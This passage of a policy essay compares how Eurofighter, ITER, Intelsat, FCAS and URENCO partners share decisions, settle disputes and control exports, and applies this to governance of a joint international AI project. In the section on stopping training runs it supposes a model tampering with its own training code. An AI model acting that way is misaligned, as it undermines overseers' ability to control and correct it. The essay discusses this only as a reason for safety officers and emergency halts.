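
| Programme | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions | Who can block a major decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
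| Eurofighter | All four governments must agree | All four governments must agree | Any government |
| ITER | Consensus, or failing that a weighted vote | All seven members must agree | Any member |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | A majority of votes, which the US held | The US plus members with another 12.5% of votes | The US |

### Unanimity at Eurofighter

NETMA, the agency that buys the aircraft for all four governments, cannot approve an upgrade itself. The governments have to agree, and their timetable of 40 working days is only a suggestion. The National Audit Office found in 2011 that they had trouble meeting this timetable, and that some important upgrades had taken up to seven years to agree and deliver.

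Britain upgraded its early aircraft alone so that they could attack targets on the ground. It asked industry for the work in June 2004, and the RAF declared the result ready for combat in July 2008. The ground-attack upgrade for the next batch was a joint project, and all four governments had to agree on the use of test aircraft and equipment. Industry received that request in April 2005, and the auditors expected the first deliveries in June 2012, so the joint upgrade was expected to take about three years longer. The need for agreement explains only part of the difference, because the joint upgrade was also a bigger job, with a forecast cost of £445 million against £119 million, and industry needed a year to come up with an acceptable proposal.

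The governments disagreed mostly because they used the aircraft differently. In 2008–09 the RAF flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while none of the other three air forces reached 4,000. Britain also needed the ground-attack upgrade sooner. When every government has to agree to a change, the one that wants it least can determine how quickly it happens.

The partners have tried to speed things up without giving up their vetoes. They agreed to merge twelve support and upgrade contracts into four and to plan upgrades in smaller steps, and Britain hoped to halve the cost and time of future upgrades. Unanimity also makes governments more willing to join a programme, since nobody can outvote them. The veto matters less where a partner can go ahead alone, as Britain did in 2004. A member of a joint AI project could likewise adapt the shared model for its own hospitals or army, but it could not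 retrain the model alone.

### ITER's mixed rule

ITER's members wanted a veto over major decisions without needing unanimity on routine ones. The ITER agreement requires the Council to be unanimous on matters including the choice of director-general, the total budget, the division of costs, the admission of new members and the voting system. On other matters, such as the annual budget within the agreed total, members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, with each vote weighted to reflect the member's contribution.

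The voting weights are in the Council's rules of procedure. If they matched members' shares of construction cost, the EU would have about 45% of the vote and each of the other six members about 9%. The EU could then win a simple majority with one other member, but would need three others for a two-thirds majority.

A unanimity rule does not always cause deadlock. ITER's Director-General, Bernard Bigot, died in May 2022, less than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia and the members imposing sanctions on it could each have vetoed any successor, but the Council appointed Pietro Barabaschi that September. The members all wanted the reactor, and none would have gained much from leaving it without a director.

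Budget decisions are harder because the Council must agree unanimously on the total, so a member that cannot fund its share can delay a realistic plan for everyone. In 2010 the Council approved a new budget and schedule only after the EU had spent months working out how to pay for its larger share.

The members do not vote on everything, though. The director-general is responsible for safety, and neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government. Council decisions on safety and licensing also need the consent of the EU, as the host party. Most importantly, ITER must obey French safety law, so the French nuclear regulator can stop work even if the Council disagrees. In January 2022 it refused to let ITER begin welding the reactor vessel until the organisation had answered questions about radiation shielding and the weight on the foundations.

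### Intelsat's falling threshold

Early Intelsat gave each member votes in proportion to its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which, according to Forethought, raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The United States had a majority, so it could decide ordinary questions alone. For fourteen important kinds of decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. If the committee could not agree within 60 days on budgets, contracts, launches or the choice of satellite system, the requirement fell to 8.5%.

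The 8.5% figure was deliberately set to equal the combined votes of Canada (3.75%), Australia (2.75%) and Japan (2%). The United States had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc.

Suppose all the European members opposed a satellite contract. The United States could collect 8.5% from Canada, Australia and Japan, four points short of the 12.5% it needed. Britain held 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, so any of them could have broken the deadlock by changing sides. If none did, the United States could go ahead after 60 days with its three allies. Europe could therefore delay a contract but not block it on its own. But the Americans had no votes to spare, so if Japan had sided with the Europeans, its 2% would have kept the contract blocked.

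The reported figures for the American share are slightly inconsistent. Forethought gives an opening share of 60.1% and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. A share of 60.1% could therefore have fallen to 49.9% (60.1% × 0.83), below a majority. The list of quotas annexed to the 1964 agreement gives the American share as 61%, which could have fallen to 50.6%, close to the reported minimum. The figure of 60.1% may be an error, or the share after the first few new members had joined.

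New members also weakened Europe's power to delay. Once the new members held their full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have had about 7%. The United States could then have found the votes it needed without any European support, as long as the threshold stayed at 12.5%.

In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The members knew who would win a vote, so they had little reason to force one. The arrangement was also temporary. The Americans expected their technical lead to shrink, and they gave up later influence in exchange for control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. The permanent agreements limited the American share to 40% from 1973, however much the country used the system, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

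### Who could decide in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill adapted Intelsat's weighted votes for an AI project. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15%, and countries "in good standing", which stay out of the project but stop frontier training, 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, including the values the AI should follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders.

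If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just over the two-thirds (66.7%) needed for a major decision. Almost any founder could block such a decision unless other countries supported it. If the eight other founders divided their 15% by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2% and the Netherlands about 0.9%. Only New Zealand could dissent without bringing the total below two thirds. Neither country would have a board seat, because seats are limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

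But companies can buy equity without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and the 52 American points would be 67.5% of them, enough for the United States to pass the two-thirds test alone.

The countries in good standing may not have votes either, because they are not members and the draft treaty in Forethought's note lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table shows the four possible cases.

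| Who has votes | Points that carry votes | US share | Share of all nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except companies that own the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States alone would have at least two thirds of the votes whenever no more than 78% of the equity carried votes. If the countries in good standing had no votes, companies would need to buy at least 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale to prevent this. The United States could also have two thirds on the first day, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and nobody could vote with the unsold equity.

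The requirement that two thirds of the founders agree would still mean that the United States needed the support of five other countries, so it is the most important protection in the plan. The draft treaty leaves it out. The draft requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. An American government with 67.5% of the votes could therefore change any rule in the treaty, including a rule that the AI must not be loyal to a single country. MacAskill probably didn't intend this, since the main proposal includes the founders' requirement and the draft is only a plain-English sketch.

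The drafters could fix this by writing the founders' test into the treaty and requiring every founder's consent to change it. They could also measure the two thirds against all the equity, including equity that carries no votes. The United States would then always need another 14.7 points. If companies held the 23 points for sale, the other founders could together block a major decision, but the countries in good standing could not.

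A commenter on the plan called it a permanent world dictatorship by the five English-speaking founders and said they would have 67% of the votes. They would have less, because Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands share in the 15%. But the commenter also asked why China or Europe would agree to such terms, and the plan has no very good answer except that they would fear being left out. It does provide for new negotiations, as Intelsat did, within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. America's allies in Intelsat could expect a better deal later because the American lead was shrinking, but with AGI the leading country might only grow stronger over those five years.

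### Two leaders for one fighter

None of these rules determines who should lead the engineering, which France, Germany and Spain could not agree on for their joint fighter.

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The programme combined a fighter with drones and a secure network called the "combat cloud". The governments gave Dassault the lead on the fighter, and Airbus the lead on the drones and the network. But they also split the fighter work roughly equally among the three countries, and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain.

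Dassault argued that the company leading a project must be able to make decisions. Airbus's German and Spanish branches could outvote Dassault two to one on an aircraft it was supposed to lead, and Dassault could not choose its own suppliers. It had designed the Rafale alone and did not want to be responsible for an aircraft it couldn't control. Eurofighter's history supports this argument, since British auditors concluded in 1995 that one company should lead future joint programmes.

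Airbus wanted equal standing on the fighter because Germany and Spain would pay about two thirds of the cost, their air forces would fly the aircraft for decades, and Airbus's engineers had experience from Eurofighter. If Airbus became a subcontractor, Germany and Spain could lose the ability to design a fighter. Airbus also said the firms had already signed an agreement on dividing the work and that Dassault was trying to reopen it. In July 2025 German media reported that France wanted about 80% of the work on the fighter, which Dassault denied.

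The governments never chose between Dassault's argument, which was stronger on engineering grounds, and Airbus's, which was stronger on political grounds. They had named a leader without giving it the power to lead, and the 2022 contract postponed the dispute to the next phase.

France and Germany also needed different aircraft. France wanted a jet that could carry its nuclear missile and land on an aircraft carrier. Germany has no carriers, and it has ordered F-35s to carry the American nuclear bombs stationed on its territory. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany did not need such a jet and questioned whether its air force needed another fighter with a pilot, according to a Reuters report in Defense News. Landing on a carrier requires stronger landing gear and limits the aircraft's weight, so the partners could not simply add that ability at the end.

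Macron and Merz tried for months to save the project. They had planned to decide its future by the end of 2025 but did not. In March 2026 they asked two mediators, one from each country, to propose a way out, but the mediators failed. Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) reports that Dassault's chief executive kept insisting the firm could build the fighter alone and opposed having it "co-managed". Macron still denied in April that the project was dead. In early June the two leaders met at a summit in Montenegro and concluded they could not break the deadlock. German officials announced the end of the €100 billion project on 8 June.

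The governments share responsibility for the collapse, although officials in both capitals blamed the companies and *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision* (Prior, 2026) also attributes it to the fight over leadership. Only the governments could decide whether the aircraft had to land on a carrier, and a different agreement between Dassault and Airbus would not have changed what the two countries' air forces needed. The French state also had some leverage over both companies, because it owned part of Airbus and was Dassault's most important customer.

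The partners still plan to develop the network, which keeps the name FCAS. Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* reported that within two days, Airbus and seven other companies were preparing to launch Team Gen 6, a mostly German alliance to build a fighter. Airbus was also looking increasingly to the Swedish manufacturer Saab, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Airbus leans towards Saab as Franco-German fighter unravels* (2026).

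By the autumn Germany was considering whether to join GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, or start a new one with Sweden and Spain. Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026) described a defence ministry paper that reportedly favoured Sweden and Spain. Days later Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said the company could join GCAP, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reports that in late November a member of the German parliament who follows air force matters backed working with Sweden and Spain, and perhaps Canada.

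A country that joined GCAP late would have less influence. *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and suggested observer status, which would give Germany no part in the design. Italy and Japan reportedly feared that a fourth partner would slow the programme and take work from their firms. The Italian government denied this and called observer status a first step towards full membership. Linnemann doubts the denial because Italy and Japan reacted coolly when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, publicly courted Germany.

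Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, wants to decide by the end of March 2027 and has ruled out building a fighter alone. GCAP is due to enter service in 2035, while an aircraft built with Sweden would not be ready until 2040 or later. In the meantime, Prior reports, the ministry may buy more F-35s, even though the original programme was meant to make Europe less dependent on American aircraft.

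Laboratories in a joint AI project could have the same argument. Suppose Mistral brought most experience and a group of German and Italian firms brought most of the money. If the founders named Mistral as leader but gave the others a majority on every technical question, they would repeat the arrangement that failed at FCAS. They could instead let the leader choose the training method, staff and suppliers, and give the other firms control over work they could do separately, such as evaluation or applications. The founders would also have to agree in advance what the model was for, because a government that wants a cheap model for public services may not need the same training run as one that wants the strongest possible model for its military.

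### Clauses for settling disputes

Arbitrators could not have saved FCAS, because they can interpret a contract but cannot make partners sign the next one. Treaties do provide ways to settle disputes over existing commitments. The table compares ITER's rules for such disputes with those in the Treaty of Almelo, URENCO's founding treaty (UK government text).

| Step | Treaty of Almelo, Article VIII | ITER Agreement, Article 25 |
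|---|---|---|
| Talks | The Joint Committee looks for a friendly settlement | The parties to the dispute consult each other |
| Help from above | The governments try to settle it themselves | The Council's chair mediates and recommends a solution |
| Outside decision | Arbitration at any involved party's request, unless another government objects on security grounds | Only if the parties agree on a procedure |
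| Result | Binding, with no appeal | Depends on what they agree |

The Almelo governments designed their arbitration rules to keep a reluctant partner from stalling. Each side appoints one member of the panel within two months. If two governments oppose the third, they jointly appoint one member, so they cannot outnumber the third on the panel. The two members choose a chair, who must be in place within three months of the request for arbitration. If anyone fails to make an appointment, any party to the dispute can ask the president of the European Court of Human Rights to make it. If the president comes from one of the three countries, the next most senior judge does so instead. The panel decides by majority.

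Any of the three governments can still stop the process by objecting on security grounds, and the treaty does not require it to prove its objection. In a company whose main asset is secret technology, almost any serious dispute could involve security. The arbitration clause is therefore strongest for disputes over money, such as royalties.

ITER's members can take disputes to mediation, but the result is not binding. The Council chair mediates, unless the chair comes from a member involved in the dispute, in which case a Council member from an uninvolved country does. The mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days of a request and finish within another 60, then write a report with a recommendation after consulting the members outside the dispute. The process may still help, because a government that rejects a neutral recommendation has to explain itself to five or six partners whose cooperation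 it needs.

An AI treaty could use ITER's quick mediation first, then Almelo's binding arbitration. It would also need a narrower security exception. The founders could let security-cleared arbitrators from uninvolved member states hear secret evidence, so that a government could keep the evidence from the public without stopping the case. They could also make all disputes over computing charges and revenue shares subject to arbitration.

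### Stopping a training run

These procedures are far too slow for an emergency. They would also be expensive for ordinary disputes, because the cost of matching the frontier keeps rising while the partners argue. The last column of the table uses CFG's estimate that the cost of a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year.

| Procedure | Time allowed | Rise in the cost of a frontier model meanwhile |
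|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter governments agree on an upgrade | 8 weeks | 21% |
| Intelsat's threshold falls | 60 days | 23% |
| ITER's mediator finishes | 90 days | 36% |
| Almelo's arbitrators take office | 3 months | 37% |

Partners should make it much easier to stop a training run than to restart one. A developer might have to halt a run within hours, for example because the model had tampered with its own training code or the security team had found an intruder copying the weights. The training software regularly saves a copy of the weights, so engineers can easily stop a run and restart from the last copy with little lost work. A mistaken halt therefore wastes some time and money, while a mistaken decision to continue could do irreversible damage.

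How many of nine founders should have to agree before a run stops? Suppose each founder, judging independently, recognises 70% of real dangers in time and mistakes 5% of harmless events for dangers.

| Founders needed to stop the run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
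| 4 | 97% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 90% | under 0.01% |
| 6 | 73% | under 0.01% |
| 9 | 4% | practically zero |

Unanimity suits a treaty amendment, but requiring it to stop a dangerous run would almost guarantee that the run continued. A threshold of two or three votes would be enough to stop it. The percentages are invented, and the founders would not judge independently. Most would rely on the same engineers' report, so they would often be wrong together. Assuming independence therefore makes the higher thresholds look worse than they would be when the report is right, and no threshold would help much when it is wrong.

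Governments are also unlikely to hold a vote within hours, especially across three or four time zones, so someone on site has to be able to act first. At ITER the director-general is responsible for safety. An AI project could give a safety officer the power to stop a run without asking anyone. The officer should work for the project rather than the company that trains the model, which would have deadlines and perhaps bonuses that depend on finishing. COMSAT had a similar conflict of interest as both Intelsat's manager and its largest voter. The founders would also have to protect the officer from being fired for an expensive false alarm, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote for dismissal. ITER's unanimity rule would go too far, since one government could then keep a bad officer in the job.

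The safety officer or any one founder could stop a run for two days without a vote. The founders would then vote on whether to keep it stopped. Keeping it stopped for up to a month would take four founders, and any longer would take a majority of them. Intelsat made it easier to go ahead as time passed, and an AI project could do the same by making a halt harder to prolong. Without a rising threshold, a minority could turn an emergency power into a permanent veto and block the project as thoroughly as the FCAS partners blocked theirs.

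A time limit would be dangerous if it forced the project to restart an unsafe model. The founders could avoid this by agreeing on tests before the run begins. A model that failed one, for instance by helping a tester design a biological weapon, would stay off until it passed, however long that took. MacAskill's draft treaty already requires the project to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety commitments that become stricter as models become more capable, and adopting the policy would take two thirds of the votes. The partners would then have their hardest arguments before any emergency, and the safety officer would only have to apply what they had agreed.

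The right to stop a run also needs a limit on its use. The leading cluster that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026 costs about $4 million a day, so a two-day halt would cost about $8 million. If each of nine founders called four such halts a year, the project would lose 72 days and almost $290 million. Limiting each founder to one halt a year would cap the loss at 18 days and about $72 million. A founder that had used its halt could still ask three others to join it in seeking another.

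MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include stopping a run, so this would be an ordinary decision, which the United States could make or refuse with its 52% of the vote. The other founders would have shutdown switches, but these are a drastic tool for a government that only wants two days to look at test results. The United States might find a short, limited right to pause easier to accept than the switches, because nobody could use it to take over the project. It would still worry about competitors, though a two-day halt would hardly matter in a race. A halt of several months might matter, unless the project had the lead that MacAskill wants it to have.

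Other decisions call for different rules, depending mostly on whether the partners can reverse them. Nobody can take back published weights, so releasing them should require two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Deploying a model is easier to undo if the project keeps an older one running for hospitals and ministries to fall back on. Intelsat's falling threshold would suit decisions on the budget for an AI project's next training run. If the partners had not agreed within, say, 30 days, the largest contributor and a few allies could go ahead, so one government with a late budget could not stop everyone.

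A founder can use its right to stop a training run only if it finds out about problems in time. ITER's Council meets twice a year, and a government that relied on such meetings would hear about a dangerous model long after training had finished. Each founder would therefore need a few of its own engineers at the laboratory, with access to the same monitoring data as the people who train the model.

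## Deciding who may buy or use the product

Partners who agree on how to build a product can still disagree about who should have it. The Eurofighter governments have argued over sales to Saudi Arabia and later to Turkey. Both times, Britain had found the customer and Germany objected.

A partner has a say over sales because it makes parts the others need. When BAE assembles a Eurofighter for a foreign air force, it needs a centre fuselage from Germany, which the German factory can export only with a licence from its own government. If Berlin refuses, BAE cannot complete the aircraft. The partners also wrote a right to block sales into their memorandum. During the development phase, industry had to inform the four governments before selling to anyone else, and the governments could forbid the sale or attach conditions, as a minister explained in Hansard (1994). Thirty years later, any of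 the four could still veto a deal, according to AFP's *Germany ready to sell Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia* (2024).

### Saudi Arabia and Turkey

In March 2018 Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent for 48 Eurofighters (BAE Systems, *Memorandum of Intent between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the UK*, 2018). The Saudi air force already had 72. In October Saudi agents killed the exiled journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who wrote a column for the Washington Post, inside their country's Istanbul consulate. Angela Merkel's government restricted arms exports to the kingdom because of the killing and Saudi Arabia's part in the war in Yemen. *Germany, Eurofighter and Saudi Arabia* (Tran 2024) gives the reported value of the blocked order as £10 billion. German firms do about 30% of the work on each aircraft, so if the money followed the work, the block cost Germany about £3 billion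 in orders and Britain about £3.7 billion.

The block angered Germany's other partners too. *L'ombre d'un doute* (Géhin and Quéau, 2021) describes a letter from the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, who was worried about the damage to British and European industry. In February 2019 the French press reported that Germany was also holding up the sale of the Meteor missile for Saudi Arabia's Eurofighters. France's economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said joint weapons programmes with Germany made no sense if export bans applied to them.

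On 7 January 2024, Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said the government would no longer oppose British plans to sell more Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia. She stressed the Saudi role in the security crisis that followed the outbreak of the Gaza war. Tran adds that the Saudis had shown interest in France's Rafale. In February 2026, Flight International reported that BAE was still hoping for an order, and that Saudi Arabia, which now wanted 54 aircraft, had also looked at the Rafale and Boeing's F-15EX.

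The Turkish sale moved faster. On 17 April 2025 Germany's outgoing government reportedly blocked about three dozen Eurofighters because Turkey had arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition mayor of Istanbul (Defence Industry Europe's *Germany blocks Eurofighter jet sale to Turkey amid political concerns* (2025)). German officials suggested to Al-Monitor (2025) that they were only leaving the decision to the next government. In July, with İmamoğlu still in prison, Germany's security council, the committee of ministers that makes the final decision on sensitive exports, approved 40 aircraft. Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025) attributes the council's earlier refusal to Turkey's tensions with Greece.

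Turkey ordered 20 Typhoons on 27 October 2025, with the first due in 2030. The UK government's *20,000 UK jobs secured as Türkiye buys 20 Typhoon jets* puts the deal at up to £8 billion and credits it with saving the assembly line at Warton in Lancashire. Jennings's *Türkiye to field Tranche 4+ Eurofighters fitted with ECRS Mk 0 radar* gives £5.4 billion for the aircraft and £2.6 billion for the training and support that the two countries agreed in March 2026.

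### Attempts to limit the veto

France and Germany tried to prevent such disputes before the Eurofighter existed. Their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, signed an accord in 1971–72 under which neither country would oppose the other's exports of jointly made weapons unless circumstances were exceptional. According to Géhin and Quéau, the accord covered only seven projects and never made clear which circumstances were exceptional. In 2012 and 2014 Germany stopped its firms from supplying parts for French armoured vehicles bound for two countries, one of them Saudi Arabia.

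France and Germany start from different arms export rules. Germany's guidelines forbid exports of war weapons to countries outside the EU, NATO and a few close allies unless a clear foreign policy or security interest justifies them. France also needs a reason to grant a licence, but has no such list of preferred countries. In 2018 France issued 159 licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and Germany issued 15. Both countries apply the EU's common criteria, which include human rights and regional stability, but no European court enforces them, so each government interprets them for itself.

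In October 2019 France and Germany exchanged letters setting a threshold for small suppliers. In September 2021 they and Spain signed a treaty that also used a threshold. The treaty took effect in June 2022 and Britain joined on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2023). The treaty text, published by the UK government as *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025), sets the threshold at 20% of the value of the finished system.

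Suppose a French firm sells an armoured vehicle for €5 million and the German parts in it cost €800,000, or 16%. Germany must license the parts without delay, and France alone decides whether the buyer is acceptable. If the German parts cost €1.1 million, or 22%, Germany can judge the sale under its ordinary rules. Spare parts, repairs and training don't count towards the value. The rule excludes some of the most contentious goods, including missiles, ammunition, tank turrets, and the engines and airframes of combat aircraft.

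The threshold doesn't apply to programmes that governments run together, such as the Eurofighter. For these, a government must tell its partners about a possible sale well before formal negotiations begin. A partner may oppose the sale only if it "compromises its direct interests or its national security". The partner has two months to object. If it does, it must hold high-level talks and try to propose an alternative. The UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026) confirms that these rules cover both existing and new programmes.

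It's hard to see how the murder of Khashoggi or the arrest of İmamoğlu compromised Germany's direct interests, so under this rule Berlin should probably have let both sales through. But the treaty doesn't define direct interests or appoint anyone to judge them, and it leaves each country's export laws in place. Its wording is close to the 1970s accord's, which Germany got around several times. Italy, the fourth Eurofighter partner, has not joined. The two-month limit may be the most useful part, because a government that has to object early does less harm to a sale than one that objects after the customer has signed.

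### Whether partners should have a veto at all

The best argument for a veto is that a government shares responsibility for what its factories help to make. Saudi Eurofighters, each with a German fuselage section, flew in the Yemen war. France's defence minister, Florence Parly, argued that the French weapons sold to Saudi Arabia since 2015 were there to defend Saudi territory, but a German minister had no duty to accept another government's judgement. In *Gegenseitiges Vertrauen durch gemeinsame Exportkontrolle* (2019), the German Green politicians Keul and Bütikofer objected to treating future European weapons as export hits from the outset and argued that security itself requires a closer look at the buyers.

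Descôtes (2019), the French ambassador to Berlin, warned in *Vom "German-free" zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen* that arms firms were starting to prefer products without German components, and that the European market alone could not pay for the next tank or fighter. The strongest evidence for this view is the Rafale. In 1985 France left the group that became Eurofighter and designed the aircraft alone, so no partner can stop its sale. A veto can also seriously harm a small supplier. Nicolas Industrie, a French maker of heavy towing vehicles, reportedly lost half its jobs when Germany blocked a delivery to Saudi Arabia.

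The German vetoes achieved little abroad. Saudi Arabia kept its 72 aircraft and could buy from other suppliers, and Germany dropped its objection because of the Gaza war, although the kingdom had not changed how it treated its critics. The vetoes did keep German industry out of new Saudi orders for five years, which many German voters wanted. That is a reasonable use of a veto if the partners know about it when they join. Britain was harmed mostly because it did not know in advance which customers Germany would refuse, or for how long.

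For some products, though, a strict veto is worth the lost orders. URENCO's governments must all agree before centrifuge technology leaves their countries, because one sale to the wrong buyer could help a state build a nuclear weapon.

Intelsat was at the other extreme. Its permanent agreements had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for telecoms, as Forethought describes. Openness suited a telephone service and served the American aim of winning over developing countries. The members' armed forces set up their own satellite systems. The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat but set up Intersputnik instead.

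### A model that most customers could not have

An AI model resembles both a fighter and a telephone network, because the same model can help a criminal break into a clinic's computers and help the clinic write letters. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it had found the model to be far better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave access to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

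Anthropic could decide this by itself. Joint owners would have had to agree on which organisations to include, which would be difficult even among friendly governments. The biggest gains in security come from helping the firms whose software runs on the most computers, and most of those are American. A Dutch or Korean minister who had helped pay for the model would also want their country's power grid and banks on the list.

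A limited release like Glasswing would still be a deployment, which under MacAskill's plan needs approval from six of the nine founders. Four founders who disliked the list of recipients could therefore stop the programme and leave everyone's software unprotected. To avoid this, the founders could fill part of the list with the organisations whose software the most people depend on, and let each founder nominate a fixed number of others. They would need to decide quickly, because if competitors were about seven months behind, a two-month objection period like the one in the export treaty would use up more than a quarter of the lead.

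Access can leak even when the list is short. Contractors got hold of a key to Mythos Preview the same month, and every organisation on a list is another place where a leak can happen. Countries left off the list would still benefit in part, because a patch to a widely used operating system protects all its users.

### A vote on each release or a general licence

MacAskill would give countries in good standing cheap access, but Forethought's draft treaty restricts it to models that the project has chosen to open up, so a model like Mythos Preview would probably stay with members. To keep its standing, a country must not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, or commit cyber attacks or other aggression against members. Members would vote on whether a country had complied. Many governments routinely hack each other, so members could use the ban on cyber attacks against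 almost any large country.

The plan gives little detail on who approves individual customers. For military exports, governments can approve a whole class in advance through a general licence. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence* (2026) for the Eurofighter covers parts but not complete aircraft, and lists the permitted destinations and purposes. Firms can send parts to France or the United States for development, production or maintenance, but final exports to the Saudi, Turkish or Qatari air forces are for maintenance only. Exporters must register, get each contract confirmed, keep records and accept inspections, and the minister can withdraw the licence at any time.

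The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/19* (2026) announced a similar licence for GCAP in September 2026, with separate rules for partners, supply-chain countries and observers. An AI project could use the same tiers, giving partners the full model, countries that supply chips or data a slightly restricted version, and observers access only for testing.

A general licence for AI would specify the countries, kinds of customer and uses that the founders accept, and each member could then serve anyone within those limits without asking.

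| Decision | MacAskill's plan | With a general licence | Can the partners undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a new model into service | Two thirds of votes and of founders | The same vote, which also sets the limits | Yes, by switching it off |
| Serving a hospital in a listed country | Not specified | The member decides alone | Yes, by closing the account |
| Serving a country that is not listed | Not specified, except through good standing | Members have a few days to object | Yes, by closing the account |
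| Publishing the weights | Two thirds of votes and of founders | The licence never covers it | No |

This is probably the better arrangement for ordinary customers, because a member that wants to sell to a tax office shouldn't need the consent of five other countries. Members can be generous with API access because they can end it the same day, whereas an exporter of fighters can at most withhold spare parts after delivery. Members would still debate dangerous abilities when they vote on a new model.

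The founders would also have to publish the lists. When six European countries planned lists of acceptable destinations for jointly made weapons in 2000, the MP Menzies Campbell asked how ministers would draw them up and whether Parliament could examine them (Hansard, 2001). Citizens would have even more reason to ask these questions about a model that their own schools and police use.

The 20% threshold would not work well for a joint AI project. Nobody can separate one country's part of a set of model weights, so the project would have to measure shares by money instead. In MacAskill's plan, the eight smaller founders together hold 15% of the equity, so only the United States would reach 20% and be able to object. If the seven governments behind the new European laboratory paid equally, each would hold about 14%, and none could object to another's customers. A better rule would let any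 two or three members object together.

Publishing the weights would also end any control over how people use the model, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. People running a published Fable 5, for example, could stop it from passing hacking requests to a weaker model. A joint project could still publish older models once freely available ones have caught up and the release would add little danger.

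The founders also need their own governments not to interfere. Servers are subject to the law of the state that hosts them, and British export law, for example, treats an electronic transfer as an export. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could order a company to switch off a model. A treaty could require each host state to license the project's transfers in advance, as Britain has done for GCAP, and to object only on grounds the founders have agreed.

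### Armies and intelligence services

Military use will probably cause the worst arguments, because members would use one model under different laws. Germany's security council must report its arms export decisions to the Bundestag within two weeks, whereas French members of parliament mainly see an annual report. If a French army unit used a joint model to choose targets, German ministers might have to answer in parliament for something they hadn't known about. Existing export rules would not settle this, because the 2021 treaty covers only goods on the EU's military list, which probably doesn't include a general-purpose model.

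Few governments would pay billions for a model that their armed forces were banned from using, and Britain kept a right to military use even at URENCO. A ban would also be hard to apply, because armies need translation, accounting and maintenance schedules just as companies do.

The founders could instead allow uses such as logistics and medical care without permission, and require the other founders' consent for choosing targets, breaking into foreign computers and mass surveillance. MacAskill's draft includes a broader commitment not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or persecute people on its own soil. Taken literally, this would forbid much of what the founders' intelligence services do abroad, so the United States and Britain would probably want to narrow it.

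Intelligence services would also disagree with the purpose of a programme like Glasswing. If the joint model found a weakness in a widely used router, the manufacturer would want to fix it, but one member's intelligence service might prefer to keep using it. Britain and the United States each have an internal procedure for deciding whether to report such flaws. A joint project would need its own procedure, and the safest default would be to tell the manufacturer within a few weeks unless several members agreed to wait.

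The project also needs a way to check that members keep to the limits. If a member's army used the model through the project's servers, the staff could see its requests, which an army would probably not accept. If the army ran its own copy, the other partners would see nothing. A compromise would be to run the copy on sealed machines that send the project only a count of requests in each forbidden category, though as of 2026 the hardware cannot yet stop a determined host from tampering with it. The partners could then punish a member that broke the rules only by refusing it the next model. This would put the member at a disadvantage after a year or so, but it could still use its existing copy to fight a short war.

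## Leaving, being expelled, and what a departing partner keeps

A government that keeps losing arguments over votes or export licences can threaten to leave. Its partners will take the threat seriously if it could bear the consequences of leaving, some of which a treaty can set in advance. The table compares the treaty for Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, with the Treaty of Almelo (UK government text) and the ITER Agreement (European Commission text).

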